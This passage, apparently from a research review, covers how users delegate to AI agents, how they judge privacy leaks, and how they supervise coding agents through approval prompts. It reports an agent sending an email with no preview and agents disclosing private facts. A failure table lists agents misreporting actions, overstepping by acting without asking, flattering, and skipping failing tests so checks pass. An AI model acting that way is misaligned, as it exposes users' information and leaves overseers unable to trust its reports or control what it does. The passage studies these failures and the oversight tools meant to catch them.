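OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. All 20 students remarked that it hadn't asked first, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most still considered the email adequate or good. One called it risky to send an email unchecked but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Another admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have let them review it first.

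The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows a wrong answer, and from "automation surprise", an aviation term for pilots' confusion when cockpit software does something correct but unexpected. In a milder case of delegation regret, eight students in the scheduling task were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

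The students also rated the email as the least successful piece of work, so some of the drop in trust may be disappointment with its quality. Disappointment less plausibly explains the wish for approval, which was significantly stronger for the email than for every other task. The schedule had the next lowest success rating, but its approval rating was only 2.55.

The task included sending the email, so sending it was not plain overreach. But the students had authorised the email before its text existed, and they seem to have wanted to authorise the text separately. One explained that there might have been something to add or leave out. Similarly, Maya's permission to write to her landlord does not cover everything the agent might put in the message.

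A student can want to approve an agent's email without feeling dread or betrayal, because a preview can be worth the effort even when mistakes are rare. Suppose a preview takes 10 cents' worth of attention and catches nine in ten mistakes, each of which would cause $20 worth of embarrassment. If p is the probability of a mistake, the preview is worthwhile when p × 0.9 × $20 is more than 10 cents, or when p is above about 1 in 180. A student who trusts the agent to write a good email 99 times in 100 should therefore still want to see the draft. The internship comparison left little to approve, since the student would read the answer before acting on it.

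The researchers designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes of any task, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file for a grade. But it had the lowest approval rating, so high stakes alone do not make people want an agent to ask first. The researchers think the email provoked a stronger reaction because it was both irreversible and visible to someone else. They can't tell which property mattered, because no task had only one of them. The agent also took the final step itself with the email, whereas in the assignment check it only identified the right file, and the student could look at the file before submitting it.

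An experiment could separate these explanations by testing one action that is permanent but private, such as deleting the only copy of a student's notes, and another that is visible but easy to undo, such as adding an entry to a shared calendar. If students wanted approval for the deletion as much as for the email, an action would not have to be visible for them to want approval. The distinction matters less for leaks, because a leak can't be undone once someone has seen the information. Maya can remove the calendar entry, but a colleague who has read it will still know what it said.

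All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first time they saw the agent do something they couldn't undo. Some of their reaction may have been surprise that would fade with use. They were also reacting to one version of one agent, and a version that showed drafts might have provoked no regret. None of the students said they would refuse to use OpenClaw, but nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks and fifteen wanted better previews.

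### Leaks that people read and approve

A preview protects people only if they notice what is wrong with the draft. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether they do. Each of 300 participants imagined one of six situations, such as replying to a mother who asks about work or posting on Facebook about a coming trip. They read fictional notes and messages, wrote their own reply and then compared it with an agent's. The researchers had selected agent replies that contained sensitive details, such as confidential company information, and did not mention privacy until participants had chosen between the replies.

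Of the participants, 48% preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. Everyone then rated how harmful it would be to disclose each sensitive detail. On average, participants' own replies contained 15.7% of the details they rated as harmful to disclose. That share would have risen to 38.4% if everyone had sent the reply they preferred and those who liked both had sent their own. It would have risen to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent the agent's instead.

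Only 85 participants rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Another 60 chose their own reply without mentioning privacy, often because it sounded more like them. Their choice prevented a leak only by accident, and they might have accepted the reply of an agent that imitated their style better. A further 64 had mostly kept harmful details out of their own replies but accepted an agent's reply that included them. More than half of this group praised the agent's reply for containing more detail. The same details made a reply more useful and more revealing, which is a problem for the break-even rule because it treats the value of the help and the probability of a leak as separate quantities.

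Zhang and colleagues' study can't show how often people would approve leaks in real life. The information was invented and nobody sent anything, so participants had little reason to read carefully. Someone who calls two drafts good has not necessarily agreed to send either. The harm ratings may also be too high, since participants gave them after the researchers had pointed out each detail and explained whom it might affect. The results don't measure how often agents leak information either, because the researchers deliberately chose replies that did. But the results weaken the case for relying on review, which 63.7% of the participants said they would want before an agent sent anything.

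In a later experiment, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, asked 450 people for three facts they were happy to share and three they did not want their colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then represented them in an online chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. For a third of the participants, the agent knew all six facts and included at least one private fact in its messages.

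Of these 150 people, only 94 said afterwards that the messages had contained anything sensitive. The other 37% seem to have missed the disclosure of something they had listed as private minutes earlier, even though the chat system displayed reminders about sensitive content. Some may have noticed the disclosure and not minded it. The survey required everyone to list three secrets, so people with few secrets may have listed something trivial. The colleague was also simulated, so disclosing a bad habit at work had no consequences.

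The results still give a rough idea of how many leaks a person stops by checking. A hundred of these participants could edit at least some messages before the agent sent them. Sixty-five noticed something sensitive, and 58 removed at least one sensitive detail. If Maya stopped 58% of leaks instead of the 90% assumed earlier, and still spent $1 worth of attention on each message, her limit would be

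p < (2 − 1) / (0.42 × 20,000) = 1 / 8,400

She could accept a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 without checking anything, so checking would hardly raise her limit. Even 58% may be too high, because some people who removed one private detail may have left another.

In the 2025 experiment, Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the agent did by itself. Some participants approved every message, some could only watch, and some had an agent that sent messages automatically unless a separate AI model flagged them as sensitive. When the agent had access to people's secrets, participants who saw only flagged messages reported 0.79 points less privacy concern on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points more trust, than those who approved every message. Participants who could only watch did not differ significantly from those who approved every message.

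People evidently felt safer when the agent asked only about risky messages, but they don't seem to have protected themselves better. Twenty-eight of the 50 who saw only flagged messages removed a sensitive detail, compared with 30 of the 50 who saw every message. The researchers also replaced participants whose agent leaked something without ever triggering a correct warning, so the results exclude cases in which the filter fails completely. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how many leaks get through.

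Participants who approved every message were less willing to use an agent that wrote their secrets into its drafts than one that knew only the facts they were happy to share, by about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. This drop is clear but modest, given that the leaky agent tried to reveal something private in every conversation. It may be modest partly because participants did not notice every disclosure.

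### The same message from a person and an agent

Maya might object to her agent disclosing something she would be willing to disclose herself. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by asking 169 people to label messages as acceptable or unacceptable. Half imagined that a person had written and sent each message. The other half imagined that the person's AI agent had found the information, written the message and sent it automatically. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information the message contained.

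Each scenario had nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, somebody tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of partner violence. The vaguest version mentioned only that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing one included Emily's name, her morning jogs at the park, her first therapy session and the place where she had attended a meeting. Participants labelled all nine versions, so the researchers could see how much disclosure each person would accept. They collected 1,650 such sets of labels across 60 scenarios.

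Delegation changed the labels, with people less tolerant of names and other identifying details when an agent sent the message. In a further exploratory analysis, the change depended on the participant's role, and delegation did not always make people less tolerant. Senders sharing their own information accepted fewer fully identifiable messages from an agent, and so did recipients. But when the message was about somebody else, recipients accepted more detailed messages from an agent if they did not identify the person.

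The wording and the recipient were the same in both groups, so it is harder to attribute the difference to the harm a disclosure would do. However, participants who were told that an agent handled the message may have assumed that the company behind the agent now had the information too. Emily's name would then have reached one more party, and a stricter label would be a reasonable response to the greater harm.

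The comparison also changed two things at once, since the agent both wrote the message and sent it without review. Participants may have objected to the missing review rather than to the AI. The students' complaints about OpenClaw make this plausible. A third group, in which an agent wrote the message and a person approved it, would have helped separate the two explanations. If participants had labelled those messages as they labelled messages from a person, the missing review would explain their objections.

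A list of forbidden facts can't fully define what counts as a leak. Maya might tell her landlord that she can't meet on Thursday because she is seeing her therapist, but still consider it a leak if her agent wrote the same sentence without being asked. Someone who estimated the agent's leak rate by comparing its messages with what Maya writes herself would not count that sentence, and would therefore get a lower figure than she would.

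### Strict beforehand, lenient in review

People seem strict in some of these experiments and careless in others, partly because of what they were thinking about when they decided. The shoppers had to answer questions about the payoffs and risks correctly before they could choose, so they knew a leak was possible. When the odds were vague, about two-thirds of those with sensitive data at stake turned down an offer that would probably have made them money. The people who compared email replies in 2024 were told nothing about privacy at first, and only 15.3% raised privacy concerns about the agent. After the researchers pointed out the sensitive details, 36.7% did.

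Reminding people about privacy isn't enough to make them notice leaks, though. The participants in the 2025 experiment had just written down their secrets, and many still overlooked them in the chat. People may find it easier to be strict about the general risk of leaks than to recognise a leak in a particular sentence, especially when the sentence is part of a useful, well-written message. Maya could refuse to connect her journal because nobody can tell her how often the agent leaks, and on the same day approve a draft that mentions her therapist.

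A user's refusal to approve a draft would be better evidence of how much risk she tolerates than her approval, because she may have approved the draft without noticing the risk. Approval records will therefore tend to make users look more tolerant of leaks than they are.

None of these experiments can show how high a failure probability users would tolerate. In the experiments on drafts and messages, participants judged disclosures they could already see, so they had no probability to accept or reject. The shopping experiment included probabilities, but none below 10%. To find a threshold like Maya's, researchers would need to offer people a useful agent at much lower leak rates, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Telling some people the exact rate and others a range would show how much of their strictness comes from not knowing the odds.

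## What surveys of AI agent users show

The surveys by Mittal and colleagues and by Wheeler and colleagues asked people with experience of AI about failures and delegation in their own lives, whereas the experiments used invented documents, simulated colleagues and losses of 60 cents. Leaks were among the most serious failures in the first survey, but privacy concern did not independently predict the desire for automation in the second. This may be because the surveys asked about different threats to privacy.

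### Failures that users report

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding agents or language models that people run on their own computers. They listed failure types from 120 posts, then had a language model search thousands more for types they had missed. The final list has 23 types in seven groups. A language model used this list to find 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

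| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Responds to criticism with flattery |
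| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips failing tests so that a check passes |

One in 40 of these failures exposed information. The leak rate can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many tasks the same users delegated without trouble. The figure is also a poor guide to how common leaks are compared with other failures, because some failures are easier to notice. One agent apologised 64 times and kept running, which a user could hardly miss, but a user may never learn that an agent sent a file to the wrong person. Mittal and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.03) between how often a type of failure came up on Reddit and how many participants in their survey had experienced it.

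The 73 participants in that survey used agents heavily, and about three-quarters worked in software engineering or research. Each read descriptions and short scenarios for five of the 23 failure types, so only 14 to 17 people judged any one type. Before seeing the scenarios, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only half described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, for example, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

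Prompting people can't help them report leaks they never discovered. Only one of the 14 people who judged exposure of information had experienced it, and with so few answers, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

### How serious a leak seems

Exposure of information scored 4.14 out of 5 for severity, just behind bypassing a security control at 4.24. Participants rated only these two types significantly more serious than the rest. About 15 people rated each type, so the order of these two means little, but the 1.06-point gap between exposure and the other types is unlikely to be chance.

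The score doesn't apply neatly to a leak like Maya's. In one of the three scenarios about exposure, a user asks an AI tool to extract the text of a scanned contract, and the result includes a stranger's name, home address and phone number. The tool doesn't expose the user's own information. A participant might call this extremely serious out of sympathy for the stranger, or out of worry that her own contract might appear in someone else's chat.

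A five-point scale also can't show how strict a person's limit should be. In the earlier example, Maya would lose 2,000 times as much from a leak as from a wrong date, but the most she can do is rate the leak 5 and the wrong date 1. Another user, who would lose only 20 times as much from a leak, might give the same ratings. Under the break-even rule, Maya's limit for leaks should be 2,000 times as strict as her limit for wrong dates, and his should be only 20 times as strict.

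In a question closer to tolerance, participants rated how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks after each failure, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The average rating after an agent bypassed a security control was 2.14, significantly lower than for the other types of failure, by 0.90 points. Mittal and colleagues report no significant drop after an agent exposed information.

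Leaks may still put users off, because a drop of half a point could easily have gone undetected with 14 raters and a correction for testing 23 types at once. These users thought a leak was very serious, but the severity score doesn't show whether one would make them delegate less.

### Hidden failures and past experience

Participants tended to rate failures as more severe when they expected them to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. This is reasonable under the break-even rule, because a hidden failure has a larger L and checking is less likely to stop it. If Maya spots a wrong date within an hour, she can correct it, but if her agent copies every message to a stranger, the damage grows until she finds out.

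Differences in experience could also produce some of this correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who only found it plausible, and 0.84 points less severe than people who thought it wouldn't happen in their work. They also tended to rate it as easier to notice. A type of failure that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated more severe and harder to notice, even if neither rating affected the other.

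Lack of experience may have raised the severity score for leaks in the same way, since 13 of the 14 raters had to imagine one. For the other failure types, 53% of the ratings came from people who had experienced the failure. If experience lowers a severity rating by about 0.7 points on average, this difference explains only about 0.3 of the 1.06 points between leaks and the other types.

People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points, than those who had only found it plausible. Mittal and colleagues link these results to the description–experience gap, the tendency to give a risk more weight after reading about it than after living with it. But the results are correlational, and the two groups answered different questions. Those with experience rated the most recent case they could remember, while the others rated how serious such a failure would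 be if it happened to them. One person may have been thinking of an agent that displayed an old test password, and another of an agent that published medical records.

The sample may also leave out the people most hurt by failures. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent agent users, so anyone who gave up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to take part. To find out whether experience makes people more lenient, researchers would have to survey the same users before and after a failure.

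### Privacy concern and the wish to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues asked about tasks instead of failures. Each of their 289 participants judged one task from each of nine areas of life, for 2,601 judgements in total. Participants said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), and rated their trust in the agent and their privacy concerns from 1 to 5. The averages for six of the areas show that greater privacy concern doesn't always come with greater reluctance to automate.

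| Area of life | Privacy concern (1–5) | Wanted automation (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.32 | 1.51 |
| Personal finance | 3.32 | 2.07 |
| Physical health | 3.16 | 1.95 |
| Work | 3.09 | 1.96 |
| Creative work | 2.46 | 1.93 |
| Learning | 2.34 | 2.26 |

People were equally concerned about privacy in mental health and personal finance, but wanted much more help with their finances. They also wanted slightly more automation in finance than in creative work, where they had far fewer privacy concerns. Someone who enjoys writing stories has a reason to keep doing it regardless of privacy.

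To separate these influences, Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each factor's association with the desire for automation, holding the others constant. Each additional point of trust was associated with wanting 0.473 points more automation. For privacy concern, the figure was 0.003 (p = .862), practically zero. Judging by the margin of error, people with the highest level of concern would want at most about 0.14 points less automation than people with the lowest.

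This result doesn't rule out a larger effect of privacy concern, because holding trust constant may hide it. Suppose each point of privacy concern lowers people's trust in an agent by half a point. Since each point of trust is associated with 0.473 points of desired automation, each point of concern would lower desired automation by about 0.24 points. The model would show this drop as an effect of trust and none of it as an effect of privacy concern, even though the concern caused it.

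Alternatively, some people may like technology in general, which makes them more trusting, less worried about privacy and keener on automation. In that case Wheeler and colleagues were right to hold trust constant, because otherwise privacy concern would seem to matter when it didn't. Participants gave all their ratings at once, so the data can't show whether privacy concern or trust came first. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that an agent had a good record of protecting data, then measuring both their trust and how much work they gave it.

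The wording of the trust question adds to the problem, because participants rated how much they trusted an agent "to complete this task" and each had to decide whether that included being discreet. If Maya gave a low rating because she feared the agent would leak her journal, that fear would count as distrust.

The model also compares tasks within the same area of life, so its estimate of the effect of privacy concern excludes anything that makes people uneasy about mental health tasks in general, including the sensitivity of the data.

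### Data practices, breaches and leaks

The survey's two privacy questions were about personal data reaching third parties and the AI system inferring sensitive information. Neither covered an agent sending something to the wrong person. That omission could explain why privacy concern was so weakly related to how much automation people wanted.

If Maya lets her agent read her journal, the company behind it may receive the text whether the agent suggests one sentence or writes the whole entry. Someone who distrusts the company therefore has a reason to refuse the agent altogether, but not much reason to prefer a little automation to a lot. The amount of automation does matter for a leak to her landlord, because an agent that only drafts messages can't send him a journal page by itself, but one that handles her email from start to finish can. A survey about this kind of leak might therefore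 show a link to automation that Wheeler and colleagues did not find.

Hacking is a different risk from deliberate data sharing by a company or an agent. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, treats fear of breaches separately from unease about companies collecting and selling information. One man said that some big company suffers a breach a couple of times a year and wondered when one would affect him. His worry came from news reports about a retailer, a carmaker and a bank, so it is weak evidence of how he would judge an email agent.

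Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted little or no automation for their reasons. The possible answers included worry about how companies use personal data, discomfort with sharing it and fear of serious mistakes. The paper doesn't report how many people chose each answer, which would be more direct evidence than the model.

### How much the help is worth

People may also seem strict because they don't value an agent's help very highly. Wheeler and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay for an automated version of each task. For communication tasks, such as drafting messages and scheduling appointments, the median was $5 a month.

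The earlier calculations assumed that Maya's agent was worth $2 to her per message. If it were worth only $5 a month, then over roughly 600 monthly messages it would be worth less than a cent per message, and her break-even leak rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2.4 million. Someone who still assumed $2 per message would mistakenly attribute her low tolerance to a strong dread of leaks rather than to how little she gained from the agent.

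The $5 figure probably understates what the help is worth. People may have named the price of a typical app, even if they would pay more if they had no cheaper option. But the calculation shows how much depends on v, which the severity ratings don't measure. A survey could ask people how much they value the help and how much they expect to lose from a leak before asking for their limit.

People with greater privacy concern were not significantly less likely to offer some payment. Among those who would pay something for a one-time service, each additional point of concern was associated with an offer about 8% higher. Perhaps people most want help with the tasks that involve the most sensitive information. If so, a sensitive task raises both v and L, and the limit need not become stricter in proportion to the harm.

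### Polls about sensitive information

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,070 US AI users with disabilities and 665 without. Its chapter *Privacy Concerns* reports that 55% would prefer a human for general technical support and 38% a chatbot. When the support involved something sensitive, such as an account number, 75% of disabled and 69% of nondisabled participants preferred a human, a net shift of no more than about one participant in five.

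Preferences shifted much more in a second pair of questions. Participants who used AI to describe images were asked whether they would rather have an AI tool or a person read sensitive information to them. If the tool did not save or share the images, 60% of blind and low-vision users and 55% of sighted users preferred the AI. If it shared the images with a technology company, those figures fell to 16% and 21%.

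These answers don't suggest that people are generally reluctant to let machines handle private matters. A human reader learns what a bank statement contains, but if a tool reads it and deletes the image, nobody else knows. People changed their minds when the tool gave the information to another party, as one would expect from contextual integrity.

However, the tool in the question shares every image. A person who rejects that tool might still accept one that shares an image once in 10,000 uses, so the answers don't reveal a tolerance threshold. The answers also concern a company's normal practice, although some participants brought up hacking and leaks themselves. Many of these participants said that nobody can take information back once it is released.

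Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 people, chosen to represent all US adults, how the growing use of AI would affect their personal information. Seventy-one percent expected it to become less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. Because the sample represents all US adults, this pessimism isn't limited to people who have used agents. But the question was only about the direction of change, so someone who expects the chance of a leak to rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million could give the same answer as someone who expects a disaster.

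The polling company YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* includes a question close to Maya's decision to let her agent answer routine email. In the survey, 28% of Americans said they definitely or probably would let AI handle their calls and messages, and reply for them, without human oversight. That task tied with negotiating a major purchase as the one people were most willing to hand over. By comparison, 57% said they definitely would not let AI drive them and their family on the highway. Replying to messages was not among the tasks people rejected most firmly, even though it can expose private information.

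The YouGov question doesn't separate fear of leaks from fear of embarrassing replies, bad decisions or losing touch with friends. YouGov also didn't tell respondents how often the AI would fail. Some may have refused because they imagined a chatbot that gets one reply in ten wrong, and they might accept a more reliable one.

### Polls about money

Money is a useful comparison because an agent can cause a large financial loss without revealing anything. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025 about five things an agent might do with their money without asking each time. The share who would be uncomfortable ranged from 56% to 74%, and was highest for applying for a loan or credit card.

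Only 1% of respondents said they had used such an agent, and most of those then described ordinary features such as overdraft protection. Respondents' discomfort may partly reflect ambiguity, since almost none of them had the experience to estimate how often an agent would make a mistake.

Consumer Reports also asked what would make people more comfortable, and four of the most popular answers were close together:

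| Safeguard | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Being able to reach a human who can override or stop the agent | 47% |
| Approving each action before it happens | 45% |
| Full reimbursement for the agent's mistakes | 44% |
| Being able to undo any action easily | 43% |

Reimbursement and an undo button both reduce the loss after a failure. If a bank refunds a mistaken payment of $20,000 within a day, Maya may lose only an hour, so she can tolerate a far higher failure rate. Neither remedy works as well for a leaked journal, since a leak can't be undone.

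A person could therefore be stricter about leaks than about payments of the same size without especially dreading leaks. To find out whether people do especially dread them, a survey would have to compare a leak with a payment that nobody will refund.

In the same survey, when respondents picked up to three major risks of financial companies using AI, 45% chose errors and 36% chose weakened data security. This gives little support to the idea that people automatically fear leaks above all other failures, since data security should then have come first. But respondents may have considered errors more likely rather than worse, and the question was about companies, not personal agents. Data security did come first when people chose what they most wanted financial services to improve.

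Polls warrant more caution when they come from companies whose products sell better if people fear agents. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. Half of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, while 38% would share their location and 34% would give it access to their calendar.

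SEON benefits if businesses believe their customers are afraid of fraud, and its chief executive used the results to recommend its service. Even so, half of respondents did not object to an agent using their card details, while only 15% would share financial information, which includes card details. Some of that half may have had no opinion. Others may have been more willing because the question about cards mentioned a purchase they wanted, whereas the question about sharing mentioned no benefit to them.

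When SEON asked about people's main concerns, 20% named an agent sharing their personal or financial information without permission, and another 20% named a scammer gaining access. This may suggest that people don't consider betrayal by their own agent much worse than theft by an outsider, but it doesn't disprove betrayal aversion, because they may have thought scammers were more likely to succeed.

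### Restricting an agent instead of abandoning it

After a costly mistake, many users may restrict what an agent does rather than stop using it. The research company Blackbox surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan for *The Delegation Contract*, asking what they would do after a costly mistake such as an agent booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Of those surveyed, 55% said they would limit the agent to non-financial tasks, 31% would carry on as before and 14% would stop using it.

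The break-even rule predicts this kind of response. Suppose Maya thinks her agent makes a mistake in one task out of 1,000, until a bad hotel booking convinces her that the rate is one in 100. If the agent's help is worth $2 per task, she should still let it answer routine email, where a mistake costs $10 and she can accept an error rate of up to one in five. But she should book hotels herself, because a booking mistake costs $500 and her limit there is one in 250.

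Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity verification, so it has an interest in the finding that 78% of respondents would trust a "Verified AI Agent" more. The result about mistakes promotes its business less directly, but the answer options may have shaped it. The only option for restricting the agent was to take away financial tasks, and respondents could not choose to have it show them each booking first. The option to keep using the agent as before also required them to treat the mistake as their own error, which may have put off some who blamed the agent but would have kept using it.

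The survey also found that 77% wanted to approve an agent's actions in advance. People seem to ask for this much less often when nobody suggests it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user when participants described in their own words how an AI system should do a task. The comparison is imperfect because the two samples come from different countries and people who wanted no automation did not answer the open question. Still, it is easy to agree with a safeguard in a survey, and the 77% may include many people who would soon tire of approving every action.

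People may also restrict agents less in practice than they expect to. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, participants who only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it more often reported giving the agent better instructions or checking its work by hand. One participant whose agent had gone beyond its task threw away the changes, redid the work and made a habit of reviewing every edit, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

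A hotel booking is a poor proxy for a leak, and taking away the agent's financial tasks would not protect Maya's journal. She could block its access to the folder that contains the journal and still use it for her calendar. If a survey asked only whether she would keep using the agent after the leak, she could truthfully answer yes, even if she never let it read her journal again.

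## How people supervise agents they already use

Usage records show how people actually supervise agents, whereas survey answers are only predictions of how they would. The most detailed public records come from coding agents, which read and change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. These records show that experienced users check fewer individual actions than newcomers do, but the failure probability those users accept is much harder to infer.

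### Letting the agent run

The AI company Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code by default showed an approval prompt before it changed a file or ran a command, but users could switch to full auto-approve. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

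Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), and more experienced people in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they watch and step in instead of approving each action.

The use of auto-approve could also have doubled without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 users auto-approve, which is 40%. Some people may also have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Following the same users over time would show how many switched, and asking them why would help separate growing trust from late discovery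 of the setting.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are paying closer attention, because users on auto-approve have to interrupt the agent to redirect it, while those who approve each action can reject a prompt instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. In its breakdown of reasons, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

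Interrupting an agent also works better for failures that can be undone. If Maya stops an agent halfway through a bad rewrite of a long document, she loses a few minutes, but stopping it just after it has emailed her journal page won't unsend the email.

### Two approval rates

People who write about approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as prompts pile up, often repeat that users approve 93% of prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, uses a separate AI model instead of the user to check the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the 93% and attributes it to telemetry, the usage data that the software sends back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97% in August 2026.

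Both figures are shares of permission prompts, so they leave out actions the agent took without asking, and the most permissive users contribute least to them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer).

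Calculating the approval rate across all prompts also gives more weight to users who see more of them. Suppose nine users see 10 prompts each and reject half, while a tenth user sees 910 and approves them all. The overall approval rate is 95.5%, although it is only 50% for nine of the ten users.

As the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, rejections fell by more than half, from 7 in 100 prompts to 3. Users may have become more tolerant or more tired, but the agent may also have made fewer objectionable requests. The mix of prompts changed too. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let certain shell commands through, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Such rules mostly remove prompts that people would have approved, which should lower the approval rate for the rest. But if cautious users moved to auto mode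 and stopped answering prompts, the rate would rise.

Future approval rates will be even harder to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so a user who never sees an approval prompt may simply have kept the default.

### Why people click "approve"

An approval rate of 97% would be ideal if 97% of requests were harmless and users rejected the other 3%, so testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a harmful request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

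Fatigue probably explains part of this result. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the beginning. Placing the dangerous command at a random point for each tester, in sessions of equal length, would rule out that explanation. If testers rejected more dangerous commands after a break, that would also suggest fatigue.

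The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be at home. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the experiment is a better guide than the approval rate to how much protection a prompt offers. At Maya's break-even leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2 per message. A prompt that stopped 13.6% of leaks would save her 27 cents per message, and one that stopped 5% would save 10 cents. If the attention needed to answer the prompt were worth more to her than the savings, she would be better off without it.

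People can also stop checking because experience has given them good reason to trust the agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish this from habituation, in which people respond less to something only because they have seen it often. They compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

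Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly. This argument is not very strong, because reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had fewer problems, and it is reasonable to inspect reliable work less closely. A better test would plant the same known defects in early and late reviews and count how many each person missed.

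Other users approve a request because they can't tell what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. To test this explanation, an experimenter could show some users the command and others a plain description of its effects, such as "this will delete 400 files outside your project". If the description made people reject many more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, then people had been approving harmful requests because they didn't understand them. This can't explain much of the result with the paid testers, since they were professionals and their command was clearly dangerous.

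Approval requests that are hard to understand are a bigger problem outside programming. Anthropic decided that users of Cowork, its agent for general office work, shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands, so it relied on limiting which files the agent could reach. Maya can read a draft email, but she couldn't be expected to judge a command her agent asked to run.

Programmers can also approve an action with less risk when they know how to reverse it. Many keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore a file after a bad edit. Anthropic used its model to classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its technology, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An experimenter could test whether knowing an action is reversible drives approval by offering the same action to two groups and telling only one that a backup exists. If the group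 not told about a backup rejected the action far more often, approval of the action would be weak evidence that people would tolerate the risk of a leak, which a backup can't undo. Email agents also take irreversible actions more often than coding agents, because their job is to send messages.

Some users may still have considered the risk and accepted it. If so, we would expect them to respond to information about it. If a user turns on auto-approve when told that one action in 10,000 does serious damage, but turns it off when told the figure is one in 100, the highest rate she tolerates is somewhere in between. If she keeps it on at both rates, she may tolerate even the higher one, or she may not have taken in the numbers. Asking her afterwards how often she expected damage would help show which is true.

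Users object more often when they are asked to approve something larger than a single command. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. But a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the gap doesn't measure concern about risk.

### Permissions people refuse

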